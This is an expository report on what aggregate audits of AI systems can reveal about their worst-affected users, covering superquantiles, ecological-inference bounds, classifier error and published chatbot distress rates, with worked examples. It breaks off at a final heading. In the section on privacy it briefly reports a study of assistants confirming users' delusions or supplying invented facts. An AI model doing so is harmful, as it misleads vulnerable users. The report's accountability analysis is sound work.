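# What aggregate audits of an AI system can and cannot show about its worst-affected users

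## What does an aggregate audit measure, and whose harm can it miss?

An algorithm audit evaluates an algorithmic system for the sake of accountability. Regulators, academics and journalists carry out audits, and companies also audit their own products. Most audits report averages, such as the share of conversations that went wrong, the error rates for women and for men, or the mean change in output after a firm adopted an assistant. An audit that reports only such figures is an aggregate audit. Even when its figures are accurate, they can be a poor guide to how the worst-affected users fare.

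*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews a field study of 5,172 customer support agents in which a generative AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Most of the gain went to less experienced and lower-skilled workers. The most experienced agents gained less, and the quality of their work occasionally fell. The split was wider in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month experiment there that gave a business assistant built on GPT-4 to a random subset of 640 entrepreneurs. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. Yet the assistant made entrepreneurs who were doing badly at the start do nearly 10% worse, while those who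 were doing well may have gained over 15%. Without a record of how each business had performed beforehand, the researchers would have found only an average near zero.

In a toy example, ten people use an assistant at work, and harm is the number of hours each loses per week, so an hour saved counts as −1. With assistant A, everyone saves one hour. With assistant B, the ten figures are −4, −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 2 and 4. Both sets average −1, so an auditor who has only the average cannot distinguish A, which helps everyone, from B, which makes one worker lose four hours a week and another lose two.

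### Why auditors often have only averages

Privacy is the most common reason that audits count conversations rather than users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Language models rated the conversations, and the researchers worked with rates and summaries of clusters. Because of privacy restrictions, they could assess each conversation only on its own, without linking it to others by the same user. They found severe potential for "reality distortion" (the AI confirms a delusion, say, or supplies invented facts) in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100. The rate doesn't show whether 1,100 people had one such conversation each or far fewer people had several.

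Company figures also depend on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. OpenAI did not break down either rate by kind of user.

The law sometimes requires aggregate figures. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. The report may not include identifiers or personal information about users. One person referred twenty times will therefore add as much to the count as twenty people referred once each.

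The organisation under audit also usually decides what access outside auditors get. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes companies that lobby against access or threaten auditors with legal action, and governments that refuse access, as the Dutch government did over its welfare-fraud system SyRI. Data on sensitive characteristics such as race are often missing because privacy rules restrict who may hold and share them. When the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the fraud-detection algorithm behind the country's childcare allowance in 2021, it had only confusion matrices (tables of correct and incorrect decisions) for each gender. These were enough to serve as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

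For comparing known groups, aggregate tables can be more reliable than flawed individual records. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting public health insurance coverage, at three levels of access: group tables only, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them. Group tables gave reliable comparisons between racial groups, even with random noise added for privacy, provided the sample was not small. Individual records did worse when an important variable was missing. Synthetic records, generated by a program to resemble real ones, regularly made disparities look smaller than they were. Zaccour and colleagues nonetheless call group tables "insufficient from an accountability perspective", because an auditor cannot use them to investigate how a bias arises.

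### Level harm and effect harm

H denotes individual harm, or how much worse off one user is. Larger values are worse, and a negative value is a benefit. "Worse off" can mean two things. A level harm is the bad outcome itself, such as a wrong diagnosis, a refused loan, or a week of suicidal thoughts. An effect harm is the difference between a user's outcome with the system and the same user's outcome without it.

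The amount of distress among a system's users can differ greatly from the amount the system causes. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. This figure measures how common those signs are among users, not how ChatGPT affected them. Some of those people were in crisis before they opened ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped some of them. Measuring ChatGPT's effect would require knowing how the same people would have fared without it.

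Statisticians express this with two potential outcomes for each user, Y(1) with the system and Y(0) without it, both scored so that larger is worse. Level harm is H = Y(1), and effect harm is H = Y(1) − Y(0). Each person either uses the system or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes happens and nobody can observe that person's effect harm. The usual name for this difficulty, used in *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022), is the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. More data does not solve it, because a company with complete logs of every conversation can know every user's level harm and still not know any user's effect harm. Giving a person the system one month and removing it the next helps only if we assume that the two months are otherwise alike and that the first does not affect the second.

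*Welfare at Risk* (Lambros and Melo, 2025) separates the same two obstacles in economics. Analysts often have only aggregate data, and even individual data show each person in only one of the two states. Kallus's case study concerns job-search counselling in France, and Lambros and Melo write about economic policies such as taxes and training programmes. Neither paper studies an AI system, but their definitions also apply to AI systems, with the system in place of the policy.

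An experiment can still estimate averages of H. If the experimenter decides at random who gets the system, the mean outcome of those who got it minus the mean outcome of those who did not estimates the mean of H, because the difference between two averages is the average of the differences. The same method works within any group the experimenter can identify. X denotes a user's recorded characteristics, such as age, job or language, and h(X) denotes the group average, which is the mean of H among users who share the same X. An experiment can estimate h(X) for effect harm even though each user's H remains unknown.

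### The superquantile

To describe the worst-off users, we need a measure of the upper end of the distribution of H. One option is a quantile. The 0.8-quantile is the smallest value that at least 80% of users do not exceed. For assistant B it is 0, because eight of the ten workers lose no time. A quantile doesn't depend on how large the values above it are, so the 0.8-quantile would still be 0 if the worst-off worker lost forty hours instead of four.

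The superquantile S_α(H) is the average harm among the worst-affected share α of users. For assistant B and α = 20% it is the average of 4 and 2, which is 3. With forty hours in place of four it would be 21. Finance knows the same quantity as conditional value-at-risk or expected shortfall. Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022), in *Superquantiles at Work*, give its standard formula, which in the present notation reads:

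S_α(H) = min over b of { b + E[max(H − b, 0)]/α }

Here b is a trial cutoff and E is the average over all users. The expression counts b for everyone in the worst-affected share, then adds all harm above b, spread over that share. If b is too low, the total is too large because it includes excess harm from people outside the share. If b is too high, the total is too large because it counts b even for people in the share whose harm is below b. The expression is smallest when b is the (1 − α)-quantile of harm.

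For assistant B, when α = 0.2 and b = 0, only the workers with values of 2 and 4 exceed b, so the average excess over all ten workers is (2 + 4)/10 = 0.6. Dividing by α and adding b gives 0.6/0.2 + 0 = 3. The same calculation gives 3.5 for b = −1 or b = 3. The minimum is 3, reached at any b from 0 to 2.

| Worst-affected share α | S_α for assistant A | S_α for assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 4 |
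| 20% | −1 | 3 |
| 30% | −1 | 2 |
| 50% | −1 | 0.8 |
| 100% | −1 | −1 |

At α = 100%, the superquantile is the plain average, and the two assistants score alike. Their scores diverge as α shrinks. The formula also works when the share isn't a whole number of people. For example, the worst-affected 25% of ten users is two and a half people, so the third worker, whose harm is 0, counts at half weight, and the result is 2.4.

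Kallus, like Lambros and Melo, measures benefit rather than harm, so the worst-affected people are in the lower tail and a low number is bad. S_α(H) is the negative of their lower-tail superquantile of benefit, so an upper bound in their papers becomes a lower bound on harm here. Laguel and colleagues use the upper tail, as this report does, but label it by p = 1 − α.

### Recorded groups, worst-affected individuals and unrecorded groups

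Suppose the audit of assistant B also records who is new to the job. The five new workers have harms of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 4, an average of −1.2. The five experienced workers have harms of −3, −2, −1, 0 and 2, an average of −0.8. Both groups gain by similar amounts on average. An auditor who wants to know how harm differs between new and experienced workers needs only these two averages.

Group averages do not show how badly the worst-affected fifth of individuals fare. The figure for that fifth is S_0.2(H) = 3, and the two people in it belong to different groups, where their colleagues' gains cancel their losses. This variation among people with the same X is called within-group spread. Kallus proved that group averages give a lower bound on the superquantile, but when within-group spread is large, that bound can be far below the true value.

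Sharma and colleagues grouped the conversations they studied by topic and found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle, against less than 1% in software development. This breakdown is valuable because an overall rate would have mostly hidden the difference, since software alone made up about 40% of use. But about 92% of the relationship and lifestyle conversations had no such rating, so the topic average describes few individual users.

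An audit can also miss harm to a group that nobody recorded. Suppose three of assistant B's ten users work in a second language, and their harms are 4, 2 and −1. Their average harm is about 1.7, a clear loss, but the audit can't show it because it didn't record who works in a second language. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 318 university students that suggests how easily this can happen. Students who engaged little with the AI assistant did not improve significantly, and in some cases did worse than students without it. Auditors comparing users by age and sex would have no reason to record engagement, which is not a demographic category.

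The superquantile bears on unrecorded groups through a second description of it that Laguel and colleagues give. S_α(H) is the highest average anyone can reach by reweighting the users, so long as no user's weight goes above 1/α times the original. It follows that no group making up at least a share α of users, recorded or not, can have an average harm above S_α(H). Any three of assistant B's users average at most 2. They may average much less, down to about −3.3, so an unrecorded group's actual harm remains a separate matter from the harm of the worst-affected individuals. (When an auditor does have each user's harm and lacks only the group labels, other methods apply.)

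### Why the worst outcomes are not the worst effects

Even in an experiment, the difference between the worst tenth of outcomes among people with the system and the worst tenth among people without it does not measure effect harm. The example below gives the number of bad days per month for ten users, first without the system and then under two hypotheses about what the system does.

| User | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
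|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| With it, hypothesis 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| With it, hypothesis 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Under both hypotheses, the ten users' counts of bad days with the system are the numbers 0 to 9. The worst tenth goes from 10 bad days to 9, and every other tenth also improves by one. Under hypothesis 1, each person has one fewer bad day. Under hypothesis 2, nine people have two fewer bad days each, but user 1 goes from one bad day to nine. The worst tenth of effects is therefore a change of −1 bad day under hypothesis 1 and +8 under hypothesis 2. No experiment, however large, could tell the two hypotheses apart, because both produce the same two lists of outcomes. Lambros and Melo make the general point that the difference between two superquantiles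 is not the superquantile of the difference.

Kallus works out the case where outcomes with and without the system each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If effects are measured as harm, the average effect on the worst-affected tenth is the overall average effect plus 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between a person's two outcomes. If ρ = 1, everyone's effect is the same and the extra term is zero. The term is about 2.5 standard deviations if the two outcomes are unrelated and 3.5 if ρ = −1, even though the experiment's data are identical in all three cases.

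The econometricians Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge, whom Kallus quotes, accept that comparing quantiles of outcomes does not give quantiles of individual effects. They recommend the comparison anyway, because they think a policymaker should choose by preferences over the two outcome distributions. Kallus replies that this treats the choice as one between two lotteries, each drawing a random person's outcome, whereas anyone concerned with equity should worry about the individuals. Which view is right depends on the purpose. The outcome distributions may be all that matters for deciding which of two populations one would rather have. But an audit of harm has to establish what the system did to people, and under hypothesis 2, the improvement in every tenth of the distribution does not answer user 1's serious complaint.

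### Harm that happened and latent risk

When harm is a yes-or-no event, such as a wrongful account closure, H is 1 for users who suffer it and 0 for the rest. Each user also has a latent risk R, the probability that they would suffer the harm. Suppose ten of 1,000 users suffered it. Every user might have had a 1% risk, or 100 users might have had a 10% risk and the other 900 none. The audit's rate is 1% in both cases, but in the second the operator could protect a specific group of 100 people. Ninety of them were unharmed, so they have the same H of 0 as the 900 users who were never at risk. An auditor has to choose whether "the worst-affected users" means the ten who were harmed or the 100 who had a 10% risk.

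Sharma and colleagues make a related distinction between disempowerment potential and actualised disempowerment. In their example, a doctor has the potential to disempower a patient by controlling both the prescriptions and the explanation of the illness, but whether this happens depends on what the doctor does. Their rating of potential applies to a conversation and is not a probability for a user, so it is not R. They identified actualised harm from signs in the transcript, such as expressed regret or action on a false belief, and found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations. They consider their figures for actualised harm likely lower bounds, since a user who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to say so.

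## What does a single overall rate say about the worst-affected group?

The simplest aggregate audit reports one number, the share p of users who suffered a yes-or-no level harm. Suppose a service wrongly closed the accounts of 50 of its 1,000 users, so p is 5%. A hundred of the users are over seventy, but the audit did not record age. The 50 cases could all be among the 900 younger users, or they could all be among the older users, which would be half of that group. The rate among older users could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

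In general, let a group make up a share α of users, let g be its rate of harm, and let r be the rate among everyone else. The overall rate is the weighted average p = αg + (1 − α)r, so g = (p − (1 − α)r)/α. The auditor doesn't know r, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting r = 0 gives the highest possible g, and r = 1 gives the lowest. Since g is also a rate between 0 and 1, the result is:

max(0, (p − 1 + α)/α) ≤ g ≤ min(1, p/α)

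The lower limit is above zero only if p and α add up to more than 1, meaning there are more harmed users than there are users outside the group. When a harm is rare, this happens only if the group includes nearly everyone. The upper limit rises as the group gets smaller, and it reaches 100% once the group's share of users is no larger than the share of users who suffered the harm.

### Ecological inference

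Social scientists call this problem ecological inference, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for areas or groups. W. S. Robinson's classic warning about it, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), used the 1930 US census. About 10% of foreign-born people aged ten or over were illiterate, against 3% of those born in the country, so among individuals the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive (0.118). But across the nine census regions, the correlation between the percentage foreign-born and the percentage illiterate was −0.619. Someone with only the regional figures might have concluded that immigrants were more literate than other Americans. The regional percentages depend only on the row and column totals of each region's two-by-two table of birthplace and literacy, and as Robinson pointed out, many different sets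 of inner cells add up to the same totals.

Three years later the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis worked out what such totals do establish. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, reproduce their example. In Chicago in 1940, 33,674 of 409,853 employed women worked in domestic service, and 27,601 of the employed women were non-white. Even if all the non-white women were domestic workers, the other 6,073 domestic workers must have been white. Between 1.6% and 8.8% of employed white women therefore worked in domestic service. For non-white women the totals allow anything from 0 to 100%. The formula above gives the same answers, with p = 8.2% and α = 93.3% for white women or 6.7% for non-white women. The totals narrow the range for the large group but not for the small one, which is the group that an auditor worried about a minority needs to measure.

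Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, prove that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value in the range occurs in some population with exactly the observed totals. Narrowing the range therefore requires a different kind of data or an added assumption. Econometricians call this partial identification. A larger sample would estimate p more precisely, but even unlimited data of the same kind would leave a range from 0 to p/α.

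Separate totals for different areas can lower the upper limit on the group's rate. Elzayn and colleagues give the bounds for several areas, each with its own rate and its own share of group members. Suppose the overall rate is 0.15% and the group is 1% of users, so the group's rate can be at most 15%. Now suppose the users are split equally between two countries with rates of 0.29% and 0.01%, and the whole group lives in the second, where it makes up 2% of users. Its rate can then be at most 0.01% / 2% = 0.5%. If the whole group lived in the first country instead, the limit would be 14.5%, only slightly below the original 15%.

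Assumptions can also narrow the range. In *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018), Jiang, King and colleagues assumed that a group's average rate changes linearly with the group's share of the local population. They tested this on 459 datasets with known true answers. In the datasets that passed their screening rules, the range shrank by about 45% on average and still contained the true answer more than 97% of the time. An auditor who has only one overall rate cannot use this method, because it requires comparing many areas. Cho and Manski recommend starting with what the data establish alone, then adding assumptions one at a time, the most plausible first, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on which assumption.

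### The worst-affected individuals

So far the group was one that somebody could define in advance, such as users over seventy. The superquantile S_α(H) concerns the individuals with the most harm, whoever they are. For a yes-or-no harm, a single overall rate is enough to calculate it exactly:

S_α(H) = min(1, p/α)

Ranking the users by harm shows why. A share p have H = 1 and the rest have H = 0. If α is larger than p, the worst-affected share α contains all the harmed users plus some unharmed ones, so its average is p/α. If α is smaller than p, everyone in it was harmed and the average is 1. The superquantile formula in the previous section gives the same result, because a trial cutoff of b = 0 gives p/α, a cutoff of b = 1 gives 1, and no other cutoff gives less than the smaller of the two.

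The overall rate p is enough to calculate S_α(H) exactly, but the result is nearly empty because it only restates p. With account closures, the worst-affected 5% of users are the 50 people who lost their accounts, and the worst-affected 10% are those 50 plus any 50 others. For every α, S_α(H) would be the same whether all 50 were over seventy or they were spread evenly across ages.

Latent risk R, a user's own probability of suffering the harm, is more interesting because it can differ among people who escaped. The average of R over all users is p, at least in a population large enough for chance to even out. The same data then give:

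p ≤ S_α(R) ≤ min(1, p/α)

The left-hand side is the superquantile's lower bound. The riskiest share of users must have at least the average risk, and they have exactly the average if everyone's risk is the same. The right-hand side is the upper bound. Since no risk is negative, the riskiest share α can hold at most all the risk, which gives an average of p/α. That average also can't exceed 1, because no individual risk does. In the earlier example of ten harmed users among 1,000, p = 1% and α = 10%. The riskiest tenth had an average risk of 1%, the lower bound, if everyone was equally at risk, and 10%, the upper bound, if 100 users carried all the risk.

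For a group defined in advance, average latent risk has the same bounds as the rate g. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) extends Duncan and Davis's bounds from yes-or-no outcomes to quantities between 0 and 1, such as probabilities. It also proves that the extended bounds are sharp if no single member makes up a noticeable share of the population.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates (0.15% of weekly users for suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% for psychosis or mania) count signs of distress, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Treating each sign as a yes-or-no outcome, the highest rates they allow in a group are:

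| Group's share of weekly users | Suicidal planning or intent | Psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 15% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 100% |

The group's lowest possible rate is zero in every row. For suicidal planning, it is zero unless the group includes more than 99.85% of users.

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the two percentages into 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. One percent of those users would be 8 million people, and 1.2 million is 15% of that. The overall rate is therefore consistent with a group of 8 million in which nearly one person in seven showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, but it isn't evidence that such a group exists.

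OpenAI reported a third category, potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, at 0.15% of weekly users. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the three percentages would count them more than once. The share with at least one sign is between 0.15%, if the categories overlap as much as possible, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all. Unless OpenAI publishes the overlap, the most we can say about a group that makes up 1% of weekly users is that no more than 37% of its members show any of the signs.

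These estimates appear to be the latest official ones. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reports more than 900 million weekly users but has no new estimates of distress. By September the number of weekly users had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents tests of how models respond in mental health conversations. At the old rate, a billion users would mean 1.5 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning. But the rate may well have changed along with the users, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

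A company can reveal much more about extreme cases by publishing one more number alongside an average. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that average and also that fewer than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for over three hours straight. The average would be 15 minutes even if one teenager in twelve spent three hours a day on ChatGPT and the other eleven spent none. Time spent doesn't measure harm, but a worried parent or regulator can learn more about heavy use from the second figure than from the average.

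### Users, messages and weeks

The share α must use the same denominator as p. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages, so an auditor applying the bound to this rate needs the group's share of messages, not its share of users. If a group that makes up 1% of users also sends 1% of messages, at most 1% of its messages can carry such signs. If it sends only 0.1% of messages, the limit is 10%, and if it sends 5%, the limit is 0.2%.

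Dividing the message rate by the user rate gives a rough estimate of how concentrated the signs are. For psychosis or mania, the message rate is one-seventh of the user rate. If a user is counted whenever at least one of their messages shows such signs, the average user in this category sends one-seventh as many messages with signs as the average ChatGPT user sends messages of any kind. That would be ten a week if the average user sends 70. For emotional attachment, where the rates are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages, the fraction is one-fifth. The calculation doesn't work for suicide because OpenAI's user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while its message figure of 0.05% also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

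The length of the period matters just as much. Suppose the same people use ChatGPT every week for a year and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning each week. The share who show signs at least once during the year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same individuals every week, to 52 × 0.15% = 7.8%, if no one shows signs in more than one week. In a group that makes up 1% of users, at most 15% can show signs in any one week, but every member could have done so within seven weeks. Measuring the same users repeatedly would show where between 0.15% and 7.8% the yearly share falls.

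A weekly rate also gives more weight to regular users. Someone who opens ChatGPT one week in four is counted in only a quarter of the year's weekly rates, so people who turn to it only in a crisis count for less in an average of those rates than they would in a yearly count of people.

### Errors in counting rare events

Nobody reads the conversations of 800 million people, so a figure such as 0.15% depends on an automated classifier. Two numbers describe its errors. Precision is the fraction of flagged users who really are cases, and recall is the fraction of real cases that the classifier flags. If q is the share of users flagged, then q × precision and p × recall are both the share of users correctly flagged, so:

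p = q × precision/recall

OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off between precision and recall and accepts some false positives to miss fewer cases, but it published neither figure and did not explain whether its estimates already correct for these errors. If 0.15% is the raw share flagged, with 50% precision and perfect recall, the true rate is 0.075%, and the limit on the rate within a group of 1% of users falls from 15% to 7.5%. With 90% precision and 30% recall, the true rate is 0.45% and the limit rises to 45%. Because the limit is the overall rate divided by α, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the overall rate moves the limit for a group of this size by a full percentage point.

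When an auditor knows precision and recall only roughly, a safe ceiling uses the highest plausible precision and the lowest plausible recall. The floor for latent risk uses the lowest plausible precision and the highest plausible recall. Recall is harder to measure. Reviewers can check precision by reading flagged conversations, but to estimate recall they have to find cases among users the classifier didn't flag. If the true rate is 0.15% and the classifier misses half the cases, reviewers would find about one missed case per 1,300 unflagged users.

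The missed cases may also be concentrated in one group, such as people who write in a language that the classifier handles badly. The bound allows for this if p is the true overall rate, but fails if the auditor uses the flagged rate instead. Suppose every flag is correct but the classifier misses half the cases, so a flagged rate of 0.15% corresponds to a true rate of 0.3%. A group of 1% could then have a true rate of up to 30%, twice the limit that the flagged rate implies.

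When a classifier judges single messages but the audit counts users, each message a user sends is another chance of a false positive. If the classifier wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless messages, and its errors are independent, about 0.1% of people who send 100 messages a week will be falsely flagged that week, and about 1% of those who send 1,000. A group of heavy users could therefore appear to have a high rate of distress even if none of them were distressed.

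## What do group averages prove about the worst-affected users?

An overall average gives a weak guarantee about the worst-affected users, namely that they fare at least as badly as the average user. Averages for separate groups give a stronger one. If an audit reports the group averages h(X), then for every share α:

S_α(H) ≥ S_α(h(X))

The left-hand side is the superquantile of individual harm. The right-hand side is the same superquantile, calculated after replacing each user's harm with the average for their group. It can be calculated from the group averages and group sizes alone, without observing any individual user's harm. The worst-affected share of users suffers, on average, at least as much harm as the right-hand side, however much users differ within groups.

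Kallus proved the inequality for the effects of a treatment, as Theorem 3.1 of his 2022 paper. Lambros and Melo prove it as their Theorem 1 and acknowledge that the two theorems are mathematically equivalent. The proof requires only that harm has a finite average, so the result also applies to AI systems. It covers both level harm and effect harm, provided the group averages are correct. For effect harm that usually takes an experiment, with groups based on characteristics that users had before they got the system. (Averages from a sample also contain sampling error, which needs separate treatment.)

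### A worked example

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to 1,000 employees, and an experiment measures how many hours a week employees in each occupation lose on average. Negative numbers are hours saved.

| Occupation | Share of employees | Average hours lost | Running share | Running total (share × average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 5% | 6 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Sales staff | 15% | 2 | 20% | 0.6 |
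| Engineers | 30% | 0 | 50% | 0.6 |
| Office staff | 50% | −2 | 100% | −0.4 |

The last figure in the table is the overall average, which would typically be reported as "the assistant saves 0.4 hours per employee per week."

We find the floor by sorting the groups from most to least harmed, as in the table, adding up share × average until the running share reaches α, and dividing by α. Translators and sales staff together make up 20% of employees, so the floor for the worst-affected fifth is 0.6/0.2 = 3 hours. For the worst-affected tenth, we count all the translators and a third of the sales staff, which gives (0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 2)/0.1 = 4 hours. So although the company gains overall, the worst-affected fifth of employees lose at least three hours a week on average, and the worst-affected tenth lose at least four.

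Lambros and Melo stress that the shares in this calculation are shares of people. Weighting the four occupations equally would give an overall average of 1.5 hours lost instead of 0.4 hours saved.

Lambros and Melo also write the calculation as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. They follow a method that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) developed for limiting the losses on investment portfolios. Let w_k be the share of users in group k and h_k their average harm. In terms of harm, the program is:

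minimise b + (1/α) Σ w_k z_k, subject to z_k ≥ h_k − b and z_k ≥ 0 for every group k

This is the superquantile formula with z_k in place of max(h_k − b, 0). Minimising lowers each z_k until it equals the larger of h_k − b and 0. For α = 10%, the best cutoff is b = 2, where z_k is 4 for translators and 0 for everyone else. The result is 2 + 0.05 × 4/0.1 = 4, as before.

Every linear program has a twin, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual is:

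maximise Σ μ_k h_k, subject to Σ μ_k = 1 and 0 ≤ μ_k ≤ w_k/α for every group k

The variable μ_k is the fraction of the worst-affected share that comes from group k. Translators are 5% of employees, so they can fill at most half of the worst-affected tenth. The maximum occurs when they fill that half and sales staff fill the other, which gives 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. With four groups, it's easier to sort them by hand than to use the programs. The programs are more useful when the floor is one step in a larger calculation, such as a confidence interval.

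### Why the floor holds

The simplest argument uses a particular tenth of the employees, made up of all 50 translators and the 50 of the 150 sales staff who lose the most hours. The translators lose six hours on average. The sales staff as a whole lose two hours on average, so the 50 who lose the most must average at least two. These 100 people therefore lose at least four hours on average, whatever the individual figures are. S_0.1(H) is the highest average in any tenth of the employees, so it must be at least 4. Kallus explains that the superquantile of individual harm is taken over all subpopulations of a given size, while the floor is taken over only those that the recorded characteristics define.

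The formal proof starts from the superquantile formula. Fix any cutoff b. The function max(H − b, 0) is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards: it is flat up to b and then rises in a straight line. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Within each group, therefore:

E[max(H − b, 0) | X] ≥ max(h(X) − b, 0)

Suppose one salesperson loses 5 hours and another saves 1, so their harms are 5 and −1, with an average of 2. If the cutoff b is 0, their average excess over the cutoff is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, but the excess of their average harm is only 2. The second figure is lower because averaging first lets the hour one person saved cancel part of the other's loss.

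The next step is to average both sides over all the groups. By the law of iterated expectations, the average of the group averages, weighted by group size, is the average over everyone. Dividing by α and adding b then gives:

b + E[max(H − b, 0)]/α ≥ b + E[max(h(X) − b, 0)]/α

This is true for every b, so the smallest value of the left-hand side, S_α(H), is at least the smallest value of the right-hand side, S_α(h(X)).

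### How good a guarantee it is

Kallus also proved that the floor is sharp, meaning that no higher floor can be derived from the group sizes and averages alone. Any set of group sizes and averages is consistent with a population in which every user has exactly the average harm of their group, and in that population the floor equals the true value.

Lambros and Melo write that their theorem is not sharp in general. The two statements are compatible because they consider analysts who have more than averages. An experiment reveals the whole distribution of outcomes in each group, with and without the system, and this information can raise the floor.

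It also helps to know what kind of harm is being measured. Suppose half of a service's users have a 10% rate of wrongful account closure and the other half have a rate of zero, so the overall rate is 5%. The group averages then set a floor of 10% on the rate among the worst-affected tenth of users. But each account is either wrongfully closed or not, so the exact rate for that tenth is min(1, p/α), where p is the overall rate and α is the tenth's share of users. This gives 50%, so the floor is unnecessary for a yes-or-no harm. The floor is more useful for latent risk, which can be 10% for every member of a group. In this example, the group averages show that the riskiest half of users have an average risk of at least 10%, whereas the overall rate alone would guarantee only 5%.

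A sharp floor can still be far below the truth. For assistant B in the earlier toy example, grouping the ten workers by experience gives a floor of −0.8 hours, a gain, for the worst-affected fifth, who actually lost an average of three hours each. A negative floor is therefore not evidence that a system is safe. In the published version of his paper, Kallus warns that the bound "may be practically uninformative" if the recorded characteristics predict individual effects badly, but adds that even weak predictors are valuable if they can show that some share of people lose on average.

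Lambros and Melo tested the lower bound on simulated data from eight markets, with 200,000 people in each. The true average loss of the worst-affected exceeded the bound by roughly 0.05 to 0.14 units of utility, depending on the share of people counted as worst-affected. They consider this close enough to be useful. However, the bound for the worst-affected quarter was only about 0.09, so the true loss was between about 1.5 and 2.5 times as large.

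### The worst-off groups and the worst-off people

Returning to the company, suppose that 50 of the 500 office staff lose seven hours a week and the other 450 save three. The office staff still average −2. If everyone else has exactly the average for their occupation, the table of averages is unchanged, but the worst-affected employees are much worse off than the floor:

| Worst-affected share | Floor, in hours lost | True figure with hidden losses in the office |
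|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 7 |
| 10% | 4 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 3 | 4.25 |
| 30% | 2 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 100% | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Half of the worst-affected tenth now work in the occupation with the best average. An analyst can identify the groups that the worst-affected people belong to, which may help in designing a better policy, as Kallus and Lambros and Melo point out. But a company that offered help only to translators and sales staff would miss the 50 people who lose the most.

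The floor also applies only to shares counted from the worst-affected person down. Kallus gives a formula for the average effect in a middle slice of the population, ordered by group average. For the second-worst tenth of employees, it gives (0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 4)/0.1 = 2 hours lost. But if employees are ordered by their individual losses, the second-worst tenth may lose less. If ten of the sales staff lost 30 hours each, the other 140 lost none, and everyone else was at the average for their occupation, the sales average would still be 2. All the losses would then fall within the worst-affected tenth, and the next tenth would lose nothing.

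### Finer characteristics

Dividing the groups further can raise the floor but never lower it. Let X′ be a finer set of characteristics, such as occupation and first language, where X was occupation alone. Within each occupation, the average of h(X′) is h(X). The floor theorem therefore applies with h(X′) in the place of individual harm:

S_α(H) ≥ S_α(h(X′)) ≥ S_α(h(X))

Suppose 100 of the office staff work in a second language, including all 50 who lose seven hours. The other 50 save three, so the average for the 100 is two hours lost. The remaining 400 office staff save three hours each. Splitting the office staff this way raises the floor for the worst-affected 30% from 2 hours to about 2.7, and for the worst-affected half from 1.2 to 1.6. The floor for the worst-affected tenth and fifth stays at 4 and 3, because the new group's average is no worse than that of the sales staff. If the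 auditor instead recorded a trait that identified exactly the 50 people who lose seven hours, the floor would equal the true figure at every share.

This result applies to the true floor, which would be calculated from exact averages. In a real sample, very small groups often have extreme averages by chance, which can push the estimated floor above the true one.

An auditor may get one table by occupation and another by language, but no table that combines the two. Neither division is finer than the other, so either could give the higher floor. Both floors are valid, so the auditor can use whichever is higher at each α. A combined table would give a floor at least as high as either of these.

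### When the floor equals the truth

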